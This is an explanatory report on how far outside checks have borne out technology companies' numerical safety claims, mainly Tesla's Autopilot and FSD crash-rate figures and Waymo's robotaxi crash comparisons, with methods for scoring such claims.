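# How technology companies' numerical safety claims have held up, and how far to discount new ones

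## What a numerical safety claim says and how to score it

In this report, a safety claim is a company's public statement about a system's safety, error rate or readiness that includes a number or a date. Companies that build self-driving cars, medical software and industrial robots publish such claims, stating how many times safer a system is than a person, how many errors it makes per thousand cases, or what year it will be on the road. Regulators, hospitals and forecasters often have to act on these claims when only the company has the data. Researchers, journalists and public agencies sometimes check the figures later, and there are now enough of these checks to ask how much of the original figure tends to hold up.

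In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software, was "10x safer". Reuters (2026) later found that much of that figure came from a mismatched comparison. Tesla had counted only crashes of its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with a national rate for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a much broader category. Marco Benedetti, a former federal crash statistician now at the University of Michigan, recalculated the figure using airbag crashes on both sides and got about 3 times instead of 10. Benedetti said even that doesn't mean the software is three times safer than a driver, because the comparison has other faults.

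### Three kinds of claim

Most safety claims are about safety gains, error rates or launch dates. A safety gain is a reduction in harm compared with people or an older system, such as "10x safer". An error rate is how often a system gets something wrong, such as the share of cancers a program misses. A launch date is a promise that a product will be ready or reach some scale by a stated time.

Whatever kind of safety claim a company makes, it matters whether the company is reporting something that has happened or projecting something that hasn't. Tesla's crashes per mile are a measurement, however flawed. Its figure of more than 32,000 lives that Full Self-Driving could save each year is a projection. According to Reuters, that figure assumes that Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the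 vehicle it replaces. No crash record could confirm or refute it. An error rate on 5,000 scans that a company has already tested is also a measurement, while the rate it expects in a hospital that hasn't yet installed the software is a projection. Launch dates are projections almost by definition, but companies also make claims about their current readiness, such as how many driverless cars they have in service, which outsiders can check immediately.

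### Five things to know before scoring

To score a claim, a reader needs to know what harm it counts, the exposure it is measured against, what it is compared with, the place and period it covers, and where the data came from.

The choice of which harm to count can change the number more than anything else. Road-safety researchers sort crashes by severity. A police-reportable crash is one a driver would ordinarily have to report, which in the United States generally means someone was hurt or the damage passed a threshold, often around $1,000. In a tow-away crash, at least one vehicle is towed from the scene, and in an airbag crash, an airbag deploys. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, keeps separate databases for police-reported, tow-away and fatal crashes. Tesla explains on its method page that it chose the tow-away database because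 the crashes in it are the closest in severity to those Tesla tracks.

How far apart these categories lie is clear from a study that filmed about 3,500 Americans driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, reweighted its results to match the ages of licensed drivers:

| What counts as a crash | Crashes per million miles |
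|---|---|
| An airbag deploys | 0.27 |
| An airbag deploys, someone is hurt, the car rolls over, or its speed changes by more than 20 mph | 2.57 |
| Any of the above, or at least $1,500 of damage or a hard jolt (roughly, police-reportable) | 6.68 |
| Every crash, minor ones included | 26.02 |

The same people driving the same miles have a crash rate almost 100 times higher in the bottom row than in the top one. A company whose cars crashed exactly as often as these drivers could count its own airbag crashes, set them against the drivers' police-reportable ones, and announce a car 25 times safer. (A collision between two cars also counts once in a tally of crashes and twice in a tally of vehicles involved, which is an easy way to lose a factor of nearly two.)

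Mismatches can also hurt a company. Self-driving firms have had to tell the government about scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, while about half of all crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Researchers at IIHS, which American insurers fund, reviewed 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged and judged only 22% serious enough for a typical person to report. Comparing the raw count with police records would make the driverless cars look far worse than they are. A like-for-like comparison uses the same definition of harm on both sides, under similar conditions.

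Exposure is the amount of activity over which the harm occurs, such as miles driven, patients seen or hours worked. Twelve crashes in 8 million miles is 1.5 crashes per million miles, though some companies prefer to publish the inverse, miles per crash. A crash count is nearly useless without exposure. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company, and 10 involving its competitor Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either because neither company disclosed its mileage. The federal reporting order doesn't require them to, and Senator Markey's office (2026) asked NHTSA to change that.

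Crash rates also vary by type of road. In the filmed study, drivers had about twice as many police-reportable or worse crashes per mile off the freeway as on it.

The comparator is the group or system to which a company compares its own system. The rate ratio is the system's rate of harm divided by the comparator's. A rate ratio of 0.2 means 80% fewer harms, which companies may advertise as "5 times safer". A company could compare its vehicles with the average American vehicle or with new cars on the same streets, which are usually harder to beat.

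With cars, the meaning of the comparison also depends on who is driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades cars by their level of automation. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) places Autopilot at this level. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions with nobody supervising, as Waymo's robotaxis do. A Level 4 crash rate therefore measures the car's own driving, while a Level 2 crash rate measures the car together with a driver who may or may not be paying attention, on the roads where drivers choose to turn the system on, which are mostly freeways. Goodall found that a claimed 43% cut in crashes for a driver-assistance system shrank to 10% after adjusting for road type.

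Companies are often vague about the place and period their safety claims cover. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper by Kalra and Paddock, notes that the American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A company that compares a new car with drivers from an earlier period counts some of the general decline in road deaths as its own safety gain.

The data usually come from the company's own logs, which can omit important incidents. Senator Markey's office points out that a crash severe enough to destroy a car's communications unit may send the manufacturer no record. In medicine, a similar concern is that a developer tests its software on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. The standard remedy is external validation, a test on data from a place the developer did not use, preferably run by people it does not employ.

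### Measures for diagnostic software

Suppose a hospital runs a program on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease it is meant to detect. The program flags 160 of the 200, so its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, is 80%. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 healthy patients, which brings the total flagged to 650. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 160 out of 650, or about 25%.

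Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same program is used in a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients are sick, and it still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, 800 of its 1,250 alarms are right, or 64%. A predictive value that a company quotes from a specialist clinic is therefore unlikely to hold in a general ward, where the disease is usually less common.

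Sensitivity has a different weakness. The developer can raise it by lowering the score that triggers the alarm, but this also produces more false alarms. Researchers avoid this problem by using the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged at every possible alarm setting. The AUC equals the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because it doesn't depend on the alarm setting or directly on how common the disease is, the AUC holds up better from one hospital to another than the other two measures. However, a decent AUC doesn't guarantee that the alarm is useful at the setting the hospital uses.

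### How much evidence a rate needs

A rate based on a small count of events is imprecise. Statisticians usually show how imprecise with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval's width relative to the rate depends on the number of events, not the number of miles. A count of ten crashes has an interval of roughly 5 to 18, whether the cars drove one million miles or a billion. Estimating a rate to within 20% either way takes about 96 events, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The airbag rate in the table above, 0.27 per million miles, falls well short of that. The filmed drivers covered about 35 million miles after weighting, so the rate comes from something like ten crashes, and the true rate could be half the reported one or nearly double it.

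A record of zero events, which companies like to quote, is compatible with a true rate above zero. Suppose a program makes no mistakes in 300 tests. If its true error rate were 1 in 100, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a rate that high is still just about compatible with a perfect score. More generally, if the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The rule of thumb is that zero events in n trials still allows a true rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A company that wants to support "fewer than 1 error in 10,000" therefore needs about 30,000 error-free trials. The trials also have to resemble real use, and someone has to check each one closely enough to notice an error.

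Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. They calculated the number of miles needed without a death as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of getting through any one mile without a death. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

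That figure assumes nobody dies during the test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, using the version of the formula that allows for failures. Meeting either requirement would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the true improvement were 5%. Excluding motorcycles from the human benchmark would raise the requirement further, because motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate and the remaining drivers have a lower death rate to beat.

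Claims about more common harms can be tested with far less driving. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Company figures about crashes can therefore be meaningful years before figures about deaths. When a company claims to have saved lives, it is worth asking how many deaths anyone has counted.

### Retained share and slip ratio

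The retained share is the part of the claimed effect left after an outside check. For a safety gain:

retained share = ln(observed rate ratio) / ln(claimed rate ratio)

In an invented example, a maker of robot forklifts says its machines injure 80% fewer workers per hour than human drivers, a claimed rate ratio of 0.2. A university team obtains the injury records and finds 50% fewer, an observed ratio of 0.5. The score is the natural log of the observed ratio divided by the natural log of the claimed ratio, which is −0.69 / −1.61, or 0.43.

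Dividing the measured percentage reduction by the claimed one would have given a higher score, 0.63, but percentages understate differences near 100. "90% fewer" and "99% fewer" sound similar, yet a system that achieves the second does a tenth as much harm as one that achieves the first. Logarithms count every halving of harm as an equal step. The forklift company claimed about 2.3 halvings, and the check found one.

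A score of 1 means the claim held up in full, and 0 means the check found no effect. The score would be negative if the forklifts injured more workers than people do, and above 1 if they did better than advertised. Uncertainty in the check carries over to the score. If the team's ratio of 0.5 had come with an interval of 0.35 to 0.71, the score could be anywhere from 0.65 down to 0.21. The score can also mislead when the claim is modest. A company that promises 5% fewer injuries and delivers 10% fewer scores about 2, mostly because the denominator is small.

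For a diagnostic tool the formula uses the AUC, with 0.5 taken off both figures because a coin toss already earns that much:

retained share = (observed AUC − 0.5) / (claimed AUC − 0.5)

If a developer claims 0.85 and an external validation finds 0.70, the tool keeps 0.20 of the claimed 0.35 above 0.5, a retained share of 0.57. An error rate with no comparator fits neither formula and stays unscored unless someone supplies a comparator.

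The score for a launch date is its slip ratio, the time the promised event took divided by the time the company said it would take. Suppose a robot maker announces in January 2020 that its picking arm will be in warehouses within 18 months, and the arm arrives in January 2024. The slip ratio is 48 months divided by 18, or 2.7. A ratio of 1 means the company was on time. If the company gave a range, it is fair to use the later end. A lesser product than the one promised doesn't count as delivery. When the promised time is short, a small delay can produce an alarming ratio, so the delay in months belongs beside the score.

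If a promise is overdue and still unmet, its slip ratio is a minimum. In November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would let drivers text at the wheel "in the next month or two". Reuters reported that six months later it still had not, so the slip ratio was at least 3 and rising. A promise that is not yet due gets no score.

Vague claims are harder to score fairly. Tesla's 2024 post described Autopilot as "~10X safer than US average" based on recent data, but gave no dates, crash counts or mileage for the figure and promised more detail later. That claim can't be scored as written, and neither can "soon" or "safer than a human" with no number attached. Scoring such claims as zero would be harsh, since some may be true. Dropping them would be worse, because forecasters may later use the scores to set a discount, which is an adjustment made to a company's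 figure before anyone relies on it. That discount would then be based only on claims precise enough to check, which probably come from the more careful companies. Vague claims therefore stay on the list, marked as unscored, with the missing information noted.

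## Tesla's crash-rate figures for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

The most widely repeated number about Autopilot came from a regulator. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode hit a tractor trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect that required a recall. Its closing report used data supplied by Tesla to calculate that crashes that deployed airbags had fallen from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, or "almost 40 percent", after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers within a lane. Musk tweeted the sentence the same day, making it Tesla's claim as well (Korosec, 2017, *Tesla's Autopilot Tech Has Made Its Cars 40% Safer*).

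NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage behind the figure. It also compared all miles driven before Autosteer was installed with all miles driven after, whether or not Autosteer was on, so even a correctly calculated figure would have measured the effect of having Autosteer in the car, not of using it.

### The missing mileage behind the 40%

Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland data-analysis firm, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017. The agency said it expected to reply by mid-April but didn't, and the firm sued in June. In July, NHTSA told the firm that it had refused the request, saying disclosure was likely to do Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The firm got the data in November 2018, 641 days after asking, and published its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

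Calculating crash rates before and after Autosteer requires each car's odometer reading when Autosteer was installed. Tesla had sent the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. The installation mileage is certain when the two readings match, but for most of the 43,781 cars they didn't match or at least one was missing.

| What Tesla's data gave | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
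|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching readings | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 odd cases | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row reproduces NHTSA's figures: 86 crashes over 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.3 per million miles, and 192 over 235.9 million miles after, or 0.8 per million. The zeros are a problem because NHTSA counted 18 crashes as happening before Autosteer in cars for which it counted no earlier miles. Leaving out those 18 crashes reduces the drop in the crash rate from almost 40% to about 22%.

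The cars with a gap between readings are a bigger problem, because NHTSA ignored the roughly 59 million miles driven during those gaps, 2.6 times the mileage it counted before installation for the same cars. The crash rate in this group fell by 77% if all the missing miles came after Autosteer was installed, rose by about 60% if they all came before, and fell by 30% if they were split evenly. The true split can't be determined from the data. However, Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the missing miles were concentrated among cars with the fewest counted miles before installation, so NHTSA probably inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate.

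That leaves the 5,714 cars with matching readings. Their rate of airbag crashes rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. News coverage of the reanalysis tended to focus on this increase, which is its weakest finding. With 32 crashes before and 64 after, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 4% to 140%. The cars make up 13% of the fleet and are not a random sample. The data exclude cars wrecked before Autopilot became available, which makes the "before" period look safer than it was. The firm's statistical model also produced the strange result that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash. The firm wrote that it couldn't judge whether the data were trustworthy, and suggested that even this group's data might be too inaccurate to measure Autosteer's effect.

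Some biases also favour Tesla. Some of the "before" miles were driven before the cars had automatic emergency braking, so some of the benefit credited to Autosteer may have come from the braking. NHTSA could have checked this by asking for data on Teslas of the same years that never got Autopilot, but it didn't.

Tesla told Electrek that the firm had thrown out all but 5,714 of the 43,781 vehicles, and that the remaining data covered about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. That is a fair objection to the 59% figure, but it doesn't support the 40% figure, which depended on the miles missing from the other vehicles' data. NHTSA said it was reviewing the analysis "with interest" and would comment "as appropriate", according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. By May 2018, before the data came out, the agency had already called its own calculation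 "cursory". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Claims Journal (2019) that an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended.

Putting the 59% rise into the retained-share formula gives about −0.9, but a score that precise would be misleading. The reanalysis showed that nobody could know how the crash rate had changed, not that Autosteer caused crashes. The claim is best marked as unsupported and left unscored.

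### Adjusting the quarterly reports for road type

Tesla began publishing its own crash rates in 2018. Each quarter it gave the average miles between crashes for cars on Autopilot, for cars driven by hand with active safety features such as emergency braking, and for cars with neither. It counted a crash when an airbag or another active restraint went off. It didn't give the total number of crashes or miles.

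From mid-2018 to early 2021, the Autopilot cars had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile than the hand-driven cars with active safety features. Goodall examined how much of that difference was due to the roads where people used Autopilot. The best evidence on where they used it was an MIT study that recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of hand-driven miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In the filmed study of American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

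If Autopilot's crash rate on freeways is f, its rate on other roads is 2.01f, and its overall rate is 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f, or 1.07f. Tesla reported an overall rate of 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles in the first quarter of 2021, so f is 22.3 and the rate on other roads is 44.9. The filmed drivers did 28% of their driving on freeways. If Autopilot cars drove the same mix, their rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6.

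The same steps barely change the rate for hand-driven Teslas, from 48.8 to 49.5, because they were already driven on roughly the national mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Averaged over all eleven quarters, it falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot did worse than hand driving. The retained share is ln(0.90) / ln(0.57) = 0.19, or about a fifth of the claimed effect.

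The 10% depends heavily on the 2.01 ratio. At a ratio of about 2.3, Autopilot's advantage disappears, and at anything higher it becomes a disadvantage. Data in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier the company prepared for European regulators, imply a ratio of about 3.5 for hand-driven Teslas in 2025, but they come from newer cars and use a stricter definition of a highway, so they don't transfer directly. In the filmed study, airbag crashes were about equally common on and off the freeway, which implies a lower ratio, but that result rests on around ten crashes. The MIT cars were mostly driven around Boston in early 2018. A fifth is a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

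Goodall also adjusted for age, since Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older and relatively few are in the high-risk youngest group. That raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment would matter when comparing Teslas with the average American driver, but matters little when comparing two sets of Teslas.

(The abstract of the preprint calls the two groups Level 2 and Level 3, while the published abstract calls them Level 1 and Level 2. The published version is right. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and the body of the preprint describes it that way.)

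In January 2023 Tesla revised all its past figures, saying it had found events counted twice, events in which no restraint had deployed, and invalid mileage records. It also merged its two categories of hand-driven miles, with and without active safety features, into one. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) found that the Autopilot rates changed by only 3.6% on average. Emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive, so nearly all hand-driven miles should have had an active safety feature running, and the merged rate should have been close to the old rate for cars with those features. Instead, it was close to the much worse old rate for cars without them.

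Tesla's revision increased Autopilot's lead over hand-driven Teslas for the first quarter of 2021 from 51% to 79%. Goodall considered several explanations, including an unusual definition of "active safety" and data missing from the revision, but couldn't confirm any of them from what Tesla had published.

### "10x safer" and "85% less crashes"

In the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles on Autopilot and one per 670,000 miles for American vehicles in general, a ratio of a little over ten (Kothari, 2024, *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*). In July 2025, a month after Tesla's robotaxis started running in Austin, Taneja used "10x safer" as a selling point for Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the claim in November at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion.

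At the same meeting, Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", based on a new method that counted only FSD miles and excluded Autopilot's. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported that Tesla's new safety page listed 715 major collisions over about 3.6 billion miles in North America, or one per 5.1 million miles, against a national average of one per 699,000. The FSD rate is about one-seventh of the national average, which is the 85% reduction.

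Reuters published its examination of both claims in May 2026, after asking 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Ten called the figures misleading marketing. Tesla didn't answer detailed questions.

Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with all tow-away crashes nationally. This difference accounts for most of the "10x", because the national figure includes cars that drove away without their airbags deploying. Tesla defends its choice of database by noting that the broader federal one consists mostly of crashes with only property damage and the narrower one covers only deaths. That is a good reason to use the tow-away database, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used every crash in it, since the database records which ones involved an airbag deployment.

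Benedetti used those records to recalculate the factor of ten as about three, and two other researchers checked the recalculation. On a log scale, the retained share is ln(3) / ln(10), or 0.48. The correction may be slightly too large, because Tesla also counts crashes that set off other restraints but no airbag.

Tesla compares the crash rate of its cars, which are 4.1 years old on average, with that of American vehicles overall, which average 12.8 years. In the intervening years, nearly all carmakers added blind-spot warnings and automatic emergency braking. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters.

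Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on in the last five seconds before impact. Federal rules require carmakers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after the system switches off. If FSD steers into a bad position, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later, Tesla counts that as a crash in a hand-driven car. The 30-second window is deliberately wide and would include some crashes that FSD had nothing to do with, so the fairest window is probably somewhere in between. Without the crash records, nobody outside Tesla can tell how much the choice of window affects the crash rate.

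The "10x" figure included Autopilot, which Tesla intends for highways, where cars cover long distances and crash less often. Tesla dropped Autopilot from the comparison in November 2025, which made it fairer and helps explain why the figure fell from 10x to 7x. The comparison is still skewed, though, because drivers use FSD mostly on highways and can turn it off whenever traffic gets difficult.

Benedetti wouldn't call even the threefold figure a measure of safety, because it corrects for the definition of a crash but not for the age of the cars, the time window or the choice of roads. It also describes people driving with FSD, so a crash the driver prevents counts in FSD's favor. Waymo avoids this problem, and much of the one about roads, by comparing its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities.

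### FSD against hand-driven Teslas

Tesla's strongest argument is that critics concentrate on the wrong comparison. The company says on its method page that the most valid test compares Teslas on FSD with Teslas driven by hand, because the same sensors record both, and that the comparison with the national average only reinforces the result. The argument has some merit, because comparing Teslas with Teslas removes the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes and most of the difference in age.

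Comparing FSD with hand-driven Teslas also produces a much smaller number. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features go about 2.3 million miles between major collisions, as TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* reported from the November 2025 page. FSD's 5.1 million miles is about 2.2 times that, compared with about seven times Tesla's national average. The hand-driven cars already go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as that average, and the airbag mismatch alone would produce a gap of about that size.

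The comparison in the European dossier also separates results by road type. It covers January to October 2025 in North America, and Tesla says the data went through a months-long audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The FSD figures include only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer.

| Type of road | Major collisions on FSD | FSD miles (millions) | FSD rate per million miles | Hand-driven rate per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
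|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 | 201 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 162 | 423 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local access (mostly residential) | 49 | 82 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

FSD has fewer major collisions per mile on every type of road, and none of the intervals for the ratio of collision rates comes close to 1. Over all miles combined, FSD has 61% fewer collisions, but 63% of its miles were on highways, against 46% of hand-driven miles. With the same mix of roads as the hand-driven cars, the reduction is about 48%. Tesla's own data therefore suggest that cars on FSD have about half as many airbag-type crashes as cars without it. If Tesla's "85% less crashes" is taken as a claim about what the software adds, its retained share is roughly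 0.35.

Even half is probably generous. Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these may affect when drivers choose to use FSD. It describes its results as associations, not estimates of cause. If people drive by hand through snow and construction zones and use FSD on clear afternoons, the hand-driven cars will look worse than they should. The five-second rule also favors FSD, because a crash more than five seconds after FSD disengages lowers FSD's count and raises the hand-driven one. The hand-driven group also doesn't appear to be limited to Hardware 4, so it probably includes older cars.

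Two further checks would help, and Tesla could run both without any new driving. It could repeat the comparison with a 30-second window, and compare the same drivers on the same roads with FSD on and off.

### The figures since then

Tesla has updated its safety page several times, and its headline claim has grown. By February 2026 it had counted 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. By July it was reporting one per 5.5 million miles, compared with one per 2.2 million for hand-driven Teslas. By November the company was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Reuters found in May that the website was still comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

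Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called the original November 2025 page "marketing puffery". *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post, is a newer and harsher attack based on the crash reports carmakers file with NHTSA. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 536 airbag crashes on highways and 414 on other roads, up 160% and 186% on the year before. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. Some of that would be expected, because city and other non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles over roughly the same period, but at Tesla's 2025 crash rates that shift would raise the overall rate by only about 7%. If crashes really have outpaced miles by more than that, either the software or the way people use it has got worse. The newsletter's title still goes too far,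 because FSD's crash rate can rise without exceeding the rate for human drivers.

Tesla has made the same kind of claim in Europe, based on much less data. In July 2026 it said FSD was 5.2 times safer than manual driving across five EU countries, based on 65 million kilometres. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, gives the underlying counts. On highways there were no major collisions in 41.9 million kilometres, which Tesla reported as "8.5 times safer" than hand-driven Teslas. Zero collisions can't produce a finite ratio, so the 8.5 must rest on some further assumption. On other roads there were six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres, for a claimed factor of 2.8. With only six events, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6.

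## Waymo's and Cruise's crash comparisons with human drivers

In 2023 Waymo and Cruise were running driverless taxis in San Francisco, and each published figures showing that its cars crashed far less often than human drivers. Waymo's figures have since held up when outside researchers checked them. Nobody has been able to check Cruise's figures, because it didn't release the mileage needed.

Both companies compared cars with nobody at the wheel to people driving in similar places, which avoids some of the problems with Tesla's figures.

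### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require it to file. For human drivers, its researchers use state databases of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways. Excluding freeways matters because injury crashes were 1.7 to 2.8 times as frequent per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff.

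The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because each Waymo in a crash counts once against Waymo's mileage. US police records for 2022 show 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles.

Waymo reports three main outcomes on its safety page: crashes that injured anyone, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Injuries to people outside the Waymo count too.

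Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark for crashes that are never reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. It divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks. Without the correction, the human injury rate on the current page would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

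Finally, Waymo adjusts for location. Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, where robotaxis spend a lot of time, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. It can't do the same for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### From 7 million miles to 271 million

Waymo (2023) first claimed 85% fewer injury crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles. The final version of the underlying paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), lowered those figures to 80% and 55%. The published injury rates imply that Waymo's count of injury crashes rose from three to four, so one crash changed the claimed reduction by about five points.

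*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles. The Verge reported 48 injuries, 18 airbag deployments and two suspected serious injuries. Waymo reported 79% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% interval, 87% to 99%).

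The table shows how the injury claim has changed. The crash counts for 2023 and 2026 are calculated from Waymo's published rates. The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the human rate as exact.

| Data through | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes | Reduction against humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | 4 | 80% (49–95%) |
| January 2025 | 56.7 | 48 | 79% (72–85%) |
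| June 2026 | 271.3 | about 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The estimate has changed little while mileage has grown 38-fold and the service has expanded to Austin and Atlanta. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan crash researcher, said in a comment published by Waymo (2026) that the consistency across locations supports the conclusions.

By June 2026 Waymo also claimed 82% fewer airbag crashes (about 80 against an expected 437), which gives an interval of roughly 77% to 85%. It claimed 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse (three against an expected 58), with an interval of about 85% to 99%. These intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes in the benchmark, such as a national figure for unreported crashes that doesn't fit a particular city.

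In June 2025, Waymo also refocused the page on the three more severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). Its reductions had been smaller for minor crashes, which are still in the public data files. Waymo's reason is that police records of minor crashes are unreliable. That is true, but readers who see only the headline figures see the more favorable part of its record.

### The insurance institute's check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, carried out the IIHS study. They began with every crash report that companies running Level 4 cars had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and cut the list down in stages:

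| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All reports filed | 1,692 |
| Duplicates removed | 977 |
| Public-road crashes with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person might have reported to police | 159 |
| Waymo's share of those | 89 |
| Waymo crashes with no human driver | 64 |

Many duplicates arose because two companies had to report the same event. General Motors, for example, owned Cruise and filed its own copy of each Cruise report. The researchers also dropped events such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car.

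To get from 736 to 159, the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They coded a crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, and one in which someone complained of pain but left the scene as probably not reportable. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. If the answer was "maybe", they counted the crash, which made the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

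The results depend heavily on which crashes the researchers counted as reportable. Before they excluded any, driverless Waymos had 372 crashes, a rate 83% higher than the police-reported rate for human drivers. Counting only the definitely reportable crashes would leave 25 and a rate 88% lower than the human one. However, Waymo would have matched the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 had been reportable, which would mean the researchers wrongly excluded 139 crashes, nearly half of those they removed.

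Police involvement provides a rough check on the researchers' judgement. The federal reports record it in 16% of the crashes the researchers coded as not reportable, 42% of those coded as possibly reportable and 68% of those coded as definitely reportable. That comes to about 180 crashes across all companies, compared with the 159 the researchers counted, so their total seems about right, if slightly low.

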